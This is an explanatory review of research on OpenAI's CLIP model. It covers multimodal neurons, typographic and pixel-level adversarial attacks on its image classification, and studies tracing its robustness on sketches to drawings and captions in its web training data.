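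One neuron fired for photographs of spiders and people dressed as Spider-Man, for comic-book drawings of the hero, and for a picture of the word "spider". A neuron in Inception v1, an older classifier, fired for photographs of faces but showed no significant response to drawings of faces or to text. Goh and colleagues borrowed the term "multimodal" from neuroscience. In 2005, neuroscientists had described a human neuron that responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, sketches of her and her written name.

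CLIP's neurons rarely stand for just one thing. A neuron for the colour yellow also fires for the words "banana" and "lemon". Another fires for Donald Trump in photographs and caricatures, and more weakly for his vice-president, Mike Pence. To study this neuron, the researchers sorted about 650 images by hand. Over 90% of the images that activated it most strongly had to do with Trump. The researchers could interpret 76% of a random sample of 50 neurons. Another 18% responded to several unrelated things, and they could make no sense of the remaining 6%.

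Many things that CLIP can recognise have no neuron of their own. OpenAI staff noticed that CLIP could often identify San Francisco as the location of their photos, and sometimes the neighbourhood, but they never found a San Francisco neuron. They believe that the model represents the city in a more complicated way, across many neurons.

### How one neuron can help and mislead

CLIP combines the activations of all these neurons into the embedding that it compares with text. Goh and colleagues simplify this step by ignoring where in the picture each neuron fires. Leaving out a scaling factor, the score for class k is then roughly

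scoreₖ ≈ Σₙ aₙ · vₙₖ

where aₙ is the activation of neuron n and vₙₖ is the weight of that neuron for class k, which depends on the text embedding of the class name. If the spider neuron has a large weight for the class "spider", then a photograph and a cartoon of a spider both raise the score for that class. In the accompanying post, also called *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), OpenAI suggests that such neurons may explain CLIP's accuracy on "surprising visual renditions".

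The sum includes how strongly a neuron fires but not what made it fire. CLIP has a finance neuron that responds to both piggy banks and rows of dollar signs. If someone pastes dollar signs over a photograph of a dog, the neuron fires, the score for "piggy bank" rises, and the model may label the photograph a piggy bank. OpenAI therefore calls CLIP's ability to generalise from literal pictures to symbols a possible "double-edged sword".

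The evidence for the harmful side of this is better than the evidence for the helpful side. Goh and colleagues found that adding text to images changed CLIP's answers, but for drawings they found only that the neurons fire. Showing that CLIP's accuracy on sketches depends on these neurons would require switching them off and testing whether accuracy falls.

We would also expect to find such neurons in a model that recognises drawings. CLIP is trained to give similar embeddings to images with similar captions, so somewhere near the output it needs features that a photograph and a cartoon of a spider share. The neurons therefore help to describe how CLIP represents drawings, but they do not show what in its training made this possible. Goh and colleagues found similar neurons in an earlier version of the model that learned to predict text instead of matching images with captions, so contrastive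 training is probably not essential.

### Attack words on 1,000 photographs

Alec Radford, who led the development of CLIP, was the first to notice that it was learning to read, and he proposed using text to attack it. Chelsea Voss, another of the researchers, ran the tests. She and her colleagues pasted the same text, in the same style of lettering, at eight fixed positions on each of 1,000 ImageNet validation images. They counted an attack as successful only if the text changed the model's top answer to the class they were aiming for.

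In one example, the model's top answer for a photograph of a Chihuahua was "Chihuahua" at 17.5%, followed by "Miniature Pinscher" at 14.3%. When "pizza" was written across the picture eight times, the top answer became "pizza" at 83.7%, and "Chihuahua" fell to 1.5%.

The table shows four of the attacks. Before the researchers added any text, the model classified 74.2% of the images correctly.

| Text on the image | Target class | Pixels changed | Success rate |
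|---|---|---|---|
| "trash" | Waste container | 7.6% | 95.4% |
| "shark" | Great white shark | 8.3% | 62.2% |
| "meow" | Siamese cat | 8.4% | 46.5% |
| Three dollar signs | Piggy bank | 7.0% | 36.4% |

Goh and colleagues report that their best attacks succeeded 97% of the time and changed about 7% of the pixels. They compare this with the adversarial patch, a sticker with a computer-optimised pattern that makes a classifier label an image as, for example, a toaster. The success rates are similar, although the two attacks were tried on different models. A typographic attack works only on a model that can read. However, the attacker doesn't need a computer or any knowledge of the model's internal workings, and Goh and colleagues say even six-year-olds could carry one out.

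The researchers searched for effective words, so these rates do not show how often an arbitrary word would work. They found "trash", "meow" and the dollar signs by looking for neurons that seemed sensitive to particular text. They found others, including "shark", "pizza" and "iPod", by having a program search the ImageNet class names for short ones that worked well. Even among these selected attacks, the success rate varies from 36% to 97% depending on the word. *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting* (2025) uses the same text positions to compare attack words on OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP, but counts only images that the model classifies correctly without the text.

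Goh and colleagues calculated the success rates over all 1,000 images, including the 258 that the model got wrong before the attack. This makes little difference for "trash", because even if all 258 were among the 954 successes, the attack would still have changed 696 of the 742 correct answers, or 94%. For the dollar signs, we can only say from the published rate that the attack changed between 14% and 49% of the correct answers.

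The four rates in the table also come from a linear probe, the kind of classifier that Radford and colleagues fitted to ImageNet on top of CLIP's encoder. The same word could be more or less effective in zero-shot classification, but Voss tried both methods and confirmed that the attacks work with each.

### The apple and the iPod

In the best-known demonstration, the researchers stuck a piece of paper reading "iPod" on a Granny Smith apple, and CLIP classified the apple zero-shot as an iPod. Gizmodo reported that the model was more confident about this answer than it had been about the unlabelled apple.

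This shows that the attack can work with a single handwritten label, without software or repeating the word eight times. But it is only one photograph, and the model's confidence provides little further evidence, because a small difference between cosines can produce a high percentage, as with the clock and the taxi.

### Stickers against changes to the pixels

Within days, Stanislav Fort's *Pixels still beat text* compared handwritten labels with the classic adversarial attack, which makes imperceptible changes to an image's pixels. Fort wrote class names on paper, scanned them, and pasted the scans onto images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as "bird", "truck" and "frog".

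He first gave every test image a sticker with the correct name. CLIP's zero-shot accuracy on the 10,000 images rose from 87.37% to 100%. CLIP could evidently read all ten labels, but the result doesn't measure how well it recognises the objects, because each sticker names the object.

Fort then tried to change the answer by altering the pixels. A program calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the probability of a chosen wrong class, and adjusts the image accordingly:

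new image = old image + step size × (rate at which the wrong class's probability rises with each pixel)

After repeating this, typically fewer than 100 times, Fort could get CLIP to give almost any answer he wanted, even when a sticker correctly named the object. If a sticker reading "deer" had made CLIP classify a bird as a deer, small changes to the pixels could also make it answer "automobile" instead.

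In Fort's other experiments, the most recent attack tended to determine the model's answer, although the title of his post suggests that pixel changes are stronger than words. When he put a new sticker on the altered image, the answer usually changed back to the word on the sticker, and when he altered the pixels again, it changed once more. The pixel attack had an advantage because it was calculated for the exact image, including the sticker, while the stickers were the same for every image. It also required access to the model.

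Fort also tried changing only part of the picture. In one example, when he changed only the pixels outside the sticker, CLIP gave "automobile" a probability of 96%, compared with 98% when he changed all the pixels. When he changed only the sticker, the attack often failed, which he suggests may be because the sticker covers a small area. The altered stickers did not work well on new images either. In his examples, CLIP then classified the image by the object rather than by the word or the altered pixels.

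Fort reports the accuracy with correct stickers but gives only examples of the attacks, so his results do not show how often each attack works. They do show that readable text in an image, even when correct, does not protect CLIP from pixel attacks. Fort thinks the stickers should not count as a traditional adversarial attack.

### Do such attacks matter outside the laboratory?

OpenAI wrote that typographic attacks are "far from simply an academic concern", since photographs of handwriting can fool the model. Noever and Miller Noever (2021) report in *Reading Isn't Believing* that, according to CLIP's creators, how much the attacks matter depends on whether anyone uses the model in the real world. In a laboratory, they write, such an attack is "more a theoretical notion", and the right training data might fix the problem.

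They answer that ordinary objects often have misleading words or pictures on them, even when nobody intends an attack. Brand names and logos are the most obvious examples. Someone who knows about Volkswagen's "bug" does not mistake the car for an insect, but a model that relies on text might. They also suggest that an airline's logo could stop such a model from recognising an aeroplane.

The researchers made dozens of test images and compared CLIP's answers with those of ResNeXt, a classifier that cannot read. CLIP classified an apple labelled "bee" as a bee with more than 98% confidence. It also answered "bee" when the label read "beetle", which was not one of the available answers. But the label did not always override the picture. When the researchers changed "Granny" to "Grannie" in a label, CLIP based its answer on the picture. The words "meat loaf" changed CLIP's answer when they appeared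 on an otherwise empty crossword grid, but they had to be larger when other words filled the background.

In another test, a small "bike" label did not change CLIP's answer for a picture of a Ford Model T, but larger "mountain bike" and "oxcart" labels did. The paper concludes that the label's size matters, but the comparison changed both size and wording, since the larger labels were exact names from the list of classes and "bike" was not.

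The evidence about logos is even weaker. CLIP classified the Hawaiian Airlines logo as a plane while the company's name was visible, although the logo contains no picture of a plane. The text helped CLIP in this case, and the logo appeared on a white background rather than on a plane's tail. Noever and Miller Noever argue convincingly that misleading text is common in the real world, but a few hand-picked images cannot show how often it would cause mistakes.

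### The comparison with people

People also find it hard to ignore words. In the Stroop test, a classic psychology experiment, they see the name of one colour printed in another, such as the word "red" in blue ink, and have to name the ink colour. They are slower and make more mistakes than when the word and the ink match.

Goh and colleagues gave CLIP the same kind of picture. They used zero-shot classification, filling the blank in "my favorite word, written in the color _____" with the names of colours. CLIP made a great many errors. The researchers point out that CLIP, unlike people, cannot take extra time over a difficult case. It therefore gives wrong answers where people would mainly be slower to respond.

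Similar effects can have different causes, so *Language-biased image classification* (Lemesle, Sawayama and colleagues, 2022) tested the resemblance more closely, using a related experiment in which people name a picture with a word printed over it. People are slower when the word is close in meaning to the picture. For example, "cat" printed on a picture of a dog slows them more than "table" does. The usual explanation is that the written word and the picture activate the same store of meanings, where similar meanings compete.

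Lemesle and colleagues printed each of 150 words on each of 274 pictures, which gave 41,100 images. Twelve of the words named broad categories, such as "animal", and 138 named specific ones, such as "dog". The words were red with a white border, centred, and small enough to leave most of the object visible. CLIP then classified the images zero-shot, choosing from either the 12 broad names or the 138 specific ones. The researchers counted how often its answer differed from the one it had given without the word, and how often the new answer fitted the word.

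| Word on the image | Names on offer | Answer changed | Share of changes that fitted the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | Broad | 92.8% | 99.3% |
| Specific | Specific | 74.0% | 93.5% |
| Broad | Specific | 41.2% | 45.7% |
| Specific | Broad | 28.3% | 36.3% |

CLIP switched to the printed word on about 69% of the images (the product of the two percentages in the second row). This is closer to an average success rate than Goh and colleagues' figures, because Lemesle and colleagues tried every word on every picture instead of searching for the best ones. It is also a zero-shot rate, but it was measured with one conspicuous word in the middle of the image and a list of 138 names, so it may not hold for a small label in a corner or for ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

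In the last two rows, the printed word is not among the available answers, but CLIP can still use its meaning, for instance by answering "animal" for a picture with "dog" written on it. About one in twelve of the new answers would fit the word by chance, and the actual shares are much higher. However, only 10% to 19% of all images switched to a fitting answer in these two conditions, and the effect is far stronger when the exact word is on the list.

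Some of the other changes probably have nothing to do with what the label means. Lemesle and colleagues also printed nonsense across the middle of the pictures. The invented words "atipol" and "alipil" changed 27% and 28% of the answers, and a random string of consonants changed 18%, compared with 58% for "animal".

### Does the interference follow meaning?

Lemesle and colleagues tested whether CLIP shows the pattern found in people. They used Word2Vec, a program that represents words as vectors, to measure how close each printed word was in meaning to CLIP's original answer. If CLIP resembled people, the words that changed its answer should have been closer in meaning to the original answer than the words that did not, but the two groups were about equally close. Similarity in spelling made no difference either, and five other CLIP encoders gave the same result.

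Written words changed CLIP's answer more often when its confidence had been low without them. Adding up evidence from the object and the lettering would produce this pattern, even without competition between similar meanings.

Lemesle and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that CLIP's encoder represents the written word "dog" differently from a picture of a dog. They printed "animal" on 156 pictures and compared the encoder's outputs for the labelled and original versions. The label made the outputs for all the labelled pictures more similar to one another, and "person" had much the same effect. If the word "animal" had the same effect as the sight of an animal, the outputs should have become especially similar to those for pictures of animals.

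Lemesle and colleagues' finding is compatible with Goh and colleagues' discovery of neurons that fire for both a spider and the word "spider", because Goh and colleagues describe individual neurons, while Lemesle and colleagues compare the encoder's whole output. A few shared neurons may be enough to change the answer even if most of the effect of lettering on the output has little to do with objects. Goh and colleagues also found neurons that respond to spelling, such as one for words ending in "-ing". In their tests, the written words that CLIP represented most like "France" included "French" and "Paris", but also "Francis". Iranmanesh and Liu describe later research that traced the effect of text to particular components in the last layers of CLIP's encoder.

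### Is the question ambiguous?

One could argue that CLIP's answers are not mistakes. The sentence "a photo of a dog" does not specify whether the photo shows a dog or the word "dog". CLIP's task is to judge how well a text fits an image, and an apple with "iPod" written on it has some connection to iPods.

Lemesle and colleagues tested this objection by changing the sentence. The percentages measure how often a specific word changed CLIP's answer when CLIP was choosing from the specific names.

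| What the sentence describes | Answers changed |
|---|---|
| A photo of the class, with no mention of writing | 74% |
| The class as the picture under some writing (three versions) | 63–70% |
| The class as the written word (three versions) | 78–88% |
| The class as the picture, with the printed word also named | 35% |

Mentioning that there was writing on the picture helped only a little, but naming the word helped much more. For a picture labelled "dog", the sentence for the class "cat" was then "a photo of the word dog written in a red font over a picture of a cat". Because the sentence for every class contains the word "dog", the lettering no longer gives one class such a large advantage. This works only if the user already knows which word is in the picture.

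The result supports part of the objection. Changing the sentences does not change the image embedding, so for many pictures the embedding must still have contained enough information to identify the object, even though CLIP had classified them by the written word. But ambiguous sentences cannot explain everything, because the linear probe that Goh and colleagues attacked uses no sentences, and the word "trash" still made it classify nearly every image as "waste container".

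## 2022 to 2025: did CLIP recognise drawings because it had seen drawings?

In 2021, CLIP did far better on sketches than a ResNet-101 with the same accuracy on photographs, but the two models differed in too many ways to tell why. In 2022, Fang and colleagues tested five possible causes: the number of training images, the kinds of images, the captions used in training, the sentences used at test time, and the contrastive loss. They measured how each affects effective robustness, which is a model's advantage, on images that differ from ImageNet's, over a classifier trained on ImageNet with the same ImageNet accuracy.

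They concluded that the kinds of images mattered most and that the other four factors contributed little or nothing. This leaves open which property of the images helps, because web data has more varied photographs than ImageNet and also contains drawings.

### ImageNet photographs with their original captions

To isolate the effect of captions, Fang and colleagues needed images with both captions and class labels. Many of ImageNet's photographs came from Flickr, and an early release listed their web addresses. The researchers used these addresses to recover the title, description and tags of 463,622 training images, and named the resulting dataset ImageNet-Captions. One photograph of a payphone, for example, is titled "A Phone Call at Night". The text includes the class name for 94% of the images.

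They trained a small CLIP model on these images and their text, and trained the same image encoder as an ordinary classifier with class labels. The classifier became much more accurate than the CLIP model on ImageNet, so the fairest comparison is with a classifier trained on only 30% of the images.

| Training | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, all images with Flickr text | 31.5% | 10.9% | 2.7% | 9.1% |
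| Class labels, 30% of the images | 29.3% | 10.8% | 3.6% | 6.0% |
| Class labels, all images | 48.7% | 21.6% | 10.8% | 15.8% |

At similar accuracy on ImageNet, the CLIP model was no better on renditions, slightly worse on sketches and a little better on ObjectNet. Across the shifted test sets, the two kinds of model had roughly the same relationship between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy on the shifted images. The CLIP model had none of the large effective robustness of OpenAI's models.

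A likely reason is that ImageNet has few drawings, so the word "banana" in a Flickr title mostly connected photographs with other photographs.

Half a million captions may be too few to learn language from, so Fang and colleagues repeated the training with the text encoder from OpenAI's CLIP, which had already learned from 400 million captions, and kept it fixed. Accuracy rose to 38.3% on ImageNet but only to 5.0% on sketches. A classifier trained with class labels on 40% of the images scored 33.8% and 4.7%, so the better text encoder gave no extra robustness to drawings.

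### The other candidates

Earlier work had ruled out the number of training images as the explanation for CLIP's effective robustness. Training on a random subset of a dataset lowers accuracy on ordinary and shifted images along the same line, so effective robustness does not change.

Fang and colleagues varied the test-time sentences in more than a hundred experiments, using different templates, different class names and even random words around the class name. Some versions increased effective robustness, but only by making the model worse at ImageNet. Replacing some of a model's answers with random guesses has the same effect, because a random guesser's accuracy is already low on photographs and drops no further on sketches.

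They also looked at models trained on ImageNet with contrastive losses that compare images with other images. These models had little or no effective robustness.

In a final experiment, the researchers tried to reproduce CLIP's robustness without a language model. They used YFCC-15M, a collection of about 15 million captioned Flickr images that does make CLIP more robust when it is trained on them. They first trained an encoder on the images alone with SimCLR, a method that teaches a model to recognise two altered copies of the same picture as a pair. They then used a simple program to search the captions for ImageNet class names, which gave labels for 11% of the images, and trained the encoder further on those labels. This classifier scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted sets. A CLIP model trained on all the images and captions scored 37.9% and 19.9%.

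A model can therefore reach most of CLIP's robustness on this dataset without learning from full sentences. Fang and colleagues still say language helps indirectly, because captions let researchers train on varied images that nobody has sorted into classes.

### Objections in favour of captions

The ImageNet-Captions model named fewer than 3% of sketches correctly, so any benefit would have been hard to detect. Feuer, Joshi and Hegde (2022), in *Caption supervision enables robust learners*, warn against assuming that trends among such inaccurate models also hold for accurate ones. They compared CLIP models with classifiers whose labels came from searching captions for class names. The classifiers were sometimes more robust than CLIP with images from LAION, a large public collection of captioned web pictures, but always less robust with images from YFCC.

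So the training method can matter, but which method is better depends on the data. The label search also changes the data, since it discards every image whose caption contains no class name. When Feuer and colleagues trained CLIP on 2.2 million YFCC images selected with their own list of names, it averaged 10.8% on the shifted sets, compared with 5.4% for 2 million random YFCC images. Much of the apparent effect of labelling may therefore come from choosing better images.

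Xue, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift*, argue from theory that the contrastive loss and the captions both make a model more robust to such shifts. Suppose most training photographs of cows show them on grass. Cows vary a lot and grass looks much the same everywhere, so an ordinary classifier more easily learns that grass means "cow". Contrastive training also requires the model to match each cow photograph with its own caption rather than another cow's. The details that distinguish one cow from another help with this if the captions mention them, but grass does not.

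Captions can also help a model learn about one class from images of another. If every photograph labelled "tree" has green leaves, a classifier may treat the leaves as essential. A photograph of a wolf with a bare tree behind it can correct this if its caption mentions the tree.

Xue and colleagues prove these advantages in a simplified model with linear encoders, and report supporting experiments with real captions. In their theory, the advantages disappear if the captions only name the class. This could partly reconcile their argument with the ImageNet-Captions result, because a title such as "A Phone Call at Night" barely describes what the payphone looks like. *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* (2024), which studies training data in which some classes are rare, also reports that more descriptive captions make CLIP more robust.

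However, learning to separate cows from grass is a different problem from recognising a cow in a few pen strokes. The theory gives a reason why captions might improve robustness in general, but it does not show that captions explain CLIP's large advantage on drawings.

### Removing the images closest to the test

CLIP might do well on ImageNet-Sketch simply because its training data included the same sketches, or nearly the same ones. Both the test images and CLIP's training data came from the web. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023), Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues searched LAION-400M, a dataset of about 400 million images, for near-duplicates of the 50,889 images in their copy of ImageNet-Sketch. They found near-duplicates of 1,553 of them, or about 3%. ImageNet's training set had near-duplicates of only 18.

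The similarity of two images here is the cosine between their embeddings in an existing CLIP model, which reflects both content and style. CLIP named about 35% of sketches correctly when the closest training image was quite different, and up to 69% when the training data contained a near-copy. This is only a correlation, because sketches that appear all over the web may also be unusually clear, and so easy to recognise even without near-copies in the training data.

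To test the cause, the researchers removed similar images and retrained CLIP from scratch. They first removed duplicates within LAION, which left about 200 million images and hardly changed CLIP's accuracy. For each test image t, they then found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set and removed every LAION image x that was closer:

remove x if s(t, x) > max s(t, z), taken over all ImageNet training images z

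Here s is the similarity. Suppose the test image is a sketch of a violin, and the closest ImageNet photograph has a similarity of 0.6 to it. The rule removes every LAION image whose similarity to the sketch is above 0.6, which would include most close copies and many other violin sketches. None of the remaining LAION images is closer to the sketch than that photograph is.

| Training data | Images removed | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R |
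|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION without duplicates | 0 | 62.1% | 48.6% | 72.6% |
| Without images closest to ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 61.6% | 43.2% | 69.6% |
| Without images closest to ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 61.7% | 45.7% | 68.3% |
| Without images closest to any of six test sets | 12.4 million | 61.5% | 42.0% | 67.3% |

Removing the images closest to ImageNet-Sketch reduced accuracy on that set by 5.4 points, or 11% of its original value. For ImageNet-R, the loss was 4.4 points, or 6%. The researchers also repeated the test with ImageNet's training images added to LAION, so that the closest remaining image would be equally similar in both datasets. The relative losses were then 10.8% for ImageNet-Sketch and 4.8% for ImageNet-R.

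In that version, the model trained without the closest sketches scored 68.3% on ImageNet and 44.8% on ImageNet-Sketch. An ordinary ImageNet classifier with the same ImageNet accuracy would be expected to score about 14% on the sketches. CLIP therefore kept an advantage of about 30 points without the close matches, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that very similar training images contributed to its advantage but were not the main cause.

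This is good evidence that CLIP did not just memorise the test. But the rule equalises only the distance to the closest image, not how many images are about that close. After pruning, LAION still had 8.9 million images close to the limit for ImageNet-Sketch, while ImageNet had 131,000. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also point out that removing sketches of dogs leaves sketches of other animals in the data. CLIP might combine what it learns from sketches of cats with what it learns from photographs of dogs.

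### Training without drawings

A year later, much of the same team tested what happens when almost all drawings are removed from the training data. For *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) sorted LAION into natural images and renditions. An annotator labelled 19,000 of the images by hand, mainly according to texture. Images with realistic fine texture, including watermarked photographs, counted as natural, and those with flat or simplified texture counted as renditions. A third label covered ambiguous cases, such as a tattoo on a clearly visible hand.

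The researchers used these labels to train classifiers to sort the remaining images. They set a high confidence threshold for accepting an image, so that about 98% of the accepted images in a validation set were classified correctly. This gave them 57 million natural images (LAION-Natural) and 16 million renditions (LAION-Rendition), and they left out about 127 million others.

They then trained CLIP models on different sets of 57 million images. The table gives average accuracy on five test sets of photographs and seven of renditions. The cleaned versions of the test sets leave out images of the wrong kind, such as photographs in ImageNet-R.

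| Training images | Photographs | Renditions | Photographs, cleaned | Renditions, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 36.9% | 22.0% | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 44 million natural, 13 million renditions | 37.3% | 40.5% | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.6% | 40.7% | 37.0% | 39.6% |

CLIP lost nearly half its accuracy on renditions when it was trained without them, and more than half on the cleaned sets. Replacing 13 million natural images with renditions restored this accuracy and barely affected accuracy on photographs. All three models learned from the same number of images, with web captions and the same contrastive loss, so those factors can't explain the difference.

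The model trained on natural images still had as much effective robustness as the others on the shifted sets of photographs, including ObjectNet. CLIP's advantages in 2021 therefore probably had at least two causes. Training on varied photographs can explain its results on objects in unusual positions, but its results on sketches depended largely on the drawings in its training data.

### Why the two experiments disagree

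Mayilvahanan and colleagues present the second result as a direct challenge to the first. They applied their sorting programs to the data left after the earlier pruning removed 12.4 million close matches, and found that at least 6.4% of it, or about 12 million images, was still renditions. There had been nearly 16 million before, so the pruning had removed only about a quarter of the clear renditions, and the model trained on the remaining data could still learn from the rest.

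The measurements are compatible. CLIP can classify the test sketches without having been trained on close matches to them, but it does much worse when its training data contains no drawings at all. The first study was correct about near-duplicates, but it could not show that CLIP can classify images in a style absent from its training data.

In the second study, the researchers did not control which objects appeared in each training set, so some objects in the rendition tests may be rare in LAION-Natural. Their rarity is unlikely to explain most of the loss, because accuracy on photographs stayed about the same. The researchers also did not study the effect of the ambiguous images. The random sample contained many of them, but the mixture of clear photographs and clear renditions did just as well without any.

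It is less certain how well the result applies to OpenAI's original model, which learned from 400 million images that OpenAI has not released. The loss of accuracy on renditions was similar for training sets from 4 million to 57 million images, which suggests that more photographs alone would not eliminate it. OpenAI's data also seems to differ from LAION's. A CLIP model trained on LAION-400M matched an OpenAI model of the same design on ImageNet, at about 63%, but scored 49.4% on sketches, compared with 42.3% for OpenAI's model.

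Some of what a model learns from photographs carries over to drawings. The model trained on natural images named 17.8% of the cleaned renditions correctly, far more than it would by guessing among hundreds of classes. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also found that a model trained on more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy on drawings. Their claim that web-scale training creates an "illusion" of coping with unfamiliar styles is therefore a little too strong.

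*Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) builds on the finding and argues for harder tests of CLIP, closer to the unfamiliar data it might be given in real use.

### From sketches of cats to sketches of dogs

In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025), Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues tested whether CLIP must train on drawings of an object to recognise sketches of it. They combined captioned photographs with images from DomainNet, which shows the same classes in several styles, including clip art, paintings and sketches. They kept the training sets at comparable sizes and always tested on sketches of the same group of classes.

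| Drawings in the training data | Accuracy on the test sketches |
|---|---|
| None | 19.5% |
| Other styles, no sketches | 30.1% |
| Other styles, and sketches of other DomainNet classes | 28.1% |
| Other styles, and sketches of objects outside DomainNet | 36.9% |
| Other styles, and sketches including the tested classes | 44.3% |

Training CLIP on clip art, paintings and other non-photographic pictures improved its accuracy on sketches, even when the training data included no sketches. Adding sketches of other DomainNet classes lowered accuracy slightly. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model had learned a shortcut. The test had it choose among all the DomainNet classes, so a model trained on sketches of only some of them might label any sketch as one of those. To check, they trained it instead with sketches of objects that were not among the possible answers, and accuracy rose to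 36.9%.

This may explain the result of the 2023 pruning experiment. The pruned LAION model kept 89% of its accuracy without training on the closest matches to ImageNet-Sketch, and Kempf and colleagues' model reached 83% of the best accuracy without training on any sketches of the tested classes. In both cases, CLIP could have learned the style from sketches of other things and the objects from photographs. Kempf and colleagues acknowledge that other factors might be responsible in the LAION experiment. Their own datasets had at most about 10 million images, and they lacked the computing power to repeat the work at LAION's scale.

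In *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025) found a similar ability with combinations of objects. They tested CLIP on images of object combinations that never occurred in its training data, and could accurately predict its performance from how often each object appeared separately in training. They studied pairs of objects rather than objects in new styles, but their results also suggest that CLIP can recombine things it has learned separately, and that it does so better when those things are common in its training data.

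Kempf and colleagues also trained ordinary classifiers on the same mixtures of styles. More variety helped the classifiers too, but CLIP was consistently more robust. On this point, Kempf and colleagues' results disagree with those of Fang and colleagues. They suggest that richer captions may explain CLIP's advantage. But DomainNet has no captions, so Kempf and colleagues had to describe its drawings with fixed sentences such as "an image of a {class}". If rich captions helped, they must have done so mainly through the photographs.

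### What differs inside robust models

Retraining shows which data makes a model robust but not what the model learns from it. *Interpreting CLIP* (Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2023) compared the image vectors of 39 models. These included robust CLIP models, versions of them fine-tuned on ImageNet, ordinary classifiers, and the CLIP models that Fang and colleagues had trained on ImageNet-Captions.

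In many of the robust models, a few entries of the vector were far larger than the rest. The researchers call these outlier features and detect them with kurtosis, a measure of how extreme the largest values in a list are:

kurtosis = average of ((hᵢ − μ) / σ)⁴

Here hᵢ is an entry of the vector, μ is the mean of the entries and σ is their standard deviation. The fourth power gives extreme entries a very large influence. Values from a normal distribution have a kurtosis of about 3, while a vector with one entry of 1 and 511 entries of 0 has a kurtosis of about 510.

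The ordinary classifiers and the ImageNet-Captions models had kurtosis close to 3. Only robust models had much higher kurtosis, and fine-tuning on ImageNet reduced both kurtosis and robustness. Crabbé and colleagues suggest that a user could check for outlier features without shifted images to test on.

High kurtosis may be a useful sign of robustness, but there is no evidence that it causes robustness. The fine-tuned models kept some of their robustness after losing their outlier features, so the features are evidently not necessary for it. Crabbé and colleagues think that large, varied training data may produce both the features and the robustness. Their robustness scores average five test sets, only two of which consist of renditions, so high kurtosis is not a sign of robustness to drawings in particular.

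They also counted how many of 1,197 labelled concepts, such as objects, colours and textures, they could detect in each model's vectors. Robust CLIP models represented more concepts than ordinary classifiers, but so did two of the three ImageNet-Captions models, which were not robust. Learning from captions seems to give a model more concepts but does not necessarily help it with unfamiliar images.

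In two of OpenAI's CLIP transformers, the direction that mattered most for classification corresponded best to the textures "meshed", "flecked" and "perforated". This is surprising if one expects a model that is good at sketches not to rely on texture. But the finding describes only one direction in each model and does not show how the models recognise sketches.

Crabbé and colleagues also mention a study by Shi and colleagues that counted YFCC images, as well as ImageNet's, as ordinary data. On that basis, no model, including CLIP, was much more robust than the others. CLIP's effective robustness therefore depends partly on using ImageNet alone as the baseline.

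Kempf and colleagues examined the internal features of their own models to find out why CLIP sometimes fails to transfer what it knows to a new style. Models trained on more styles shared more features between sketches and other pictures. Quickdraw, DomainNet's collection of very simple doodles, was the exception. A model trained on doodles of some classes correctly named 50.7% of the doodles of those classes, but only 1.7% of the doodles of other classes.

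The researchers first suspected the captions, because half of them named the style. When they removed the style names, the model's final embeddings of doodles moved closer to those of other pictures, but accuracy on the unseen classes fell to 0.7%. They then traced which neurons contributed most to each answer. Doodles shared fewer of these neurons with other styles than the other styles shared with each other. The model seems to have learned to process doodles separately, so what it knew about an object from photographs and paintings did little to help it recognise a doodle of that object. The shortcut that Kempf and colleagues found with sketches could also have contributed, because the doodles in training, like the sketches, covered only some of the possible answers.

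## 2022 to 2023: captions that repeat printed words taught the models to read

The kinds of images in CLIP's training data largely explain why it recognises sketches, and the captions of those images may explain why it reads. Many captions on the web repeat words printed in the picture, such as the title on a book cover, and a contrastive model can match the picture to its caption by recognising the lettering. In 2023, several research groups measured how common such pairs are and trained models with and without them.

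### Why the contrastive loss rewards reading

The contrastive loss is small when the model gives the true caption a large share of the probability among all the captions in the batch. Suppose a batch contains 300 book covers, each with its title and author as the caption. A model that can recognise books but can't read narrows the choice to 300 captions. If it divides the probability equally among them, its loss for each cover is −log(1/300), or about 5.7. A model that can read the titles gives the right caption a share close to 1, so its loss is close to 0, even if it has learned nothing about what books look like.

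Radenovic, Dubey and colleagues (2023), in *Filtering, Distillation, and Hard Negatives for Vision-Language Pre-Training*, warned that training on captions that repeat words printed in the image can teach a model to spot text instead of teaching it about objects. They looked through examples from LAION and estimated that up to 30% of the images contain part of their caption. They therefore removed every pair in which a text-recognition program found at least five consecutive characters of the caption in the image.

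### How often captions repeat printed words

Lin, He and colleagues (2023), in *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, call a caption that repeats words from its image a parrot caption. They ran a text-recognition program on nearly 2 billion images from LAION-2B, the English part of a later and larger LAION release, and calculated for each pair

repeated share = caption words that appear in the image / all words in the caption

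One example is a mug captioned "Best Sheep Trainer Alive Frosted Glass Mug". The first four of the seven words are printed on the mug, so 57% of the caption's words repeat printed text.

The program found text in 54.6% of the images. The table gives the average repeated share, both for exact matches alone and with similarly spelled words included.

| | Exact matches | Similar spellings included |
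|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 15.4% | 30.5% |
| Pairs whose image contains text | 28.2% | 55.8% |

The figures for exact matches are probably too low, because the program misreads some words, and those for similar words may be too high, because two similar words are not always the same word. In about 61% of the images with text, at least one word in the image also appears in the caption. The shared word could be as common as "the", so this percentage overstates how many captions depend on the lettering. An early version of the paper put the figure at over 90%, but Lin and colleagues corrected it to over 60% in the published version.

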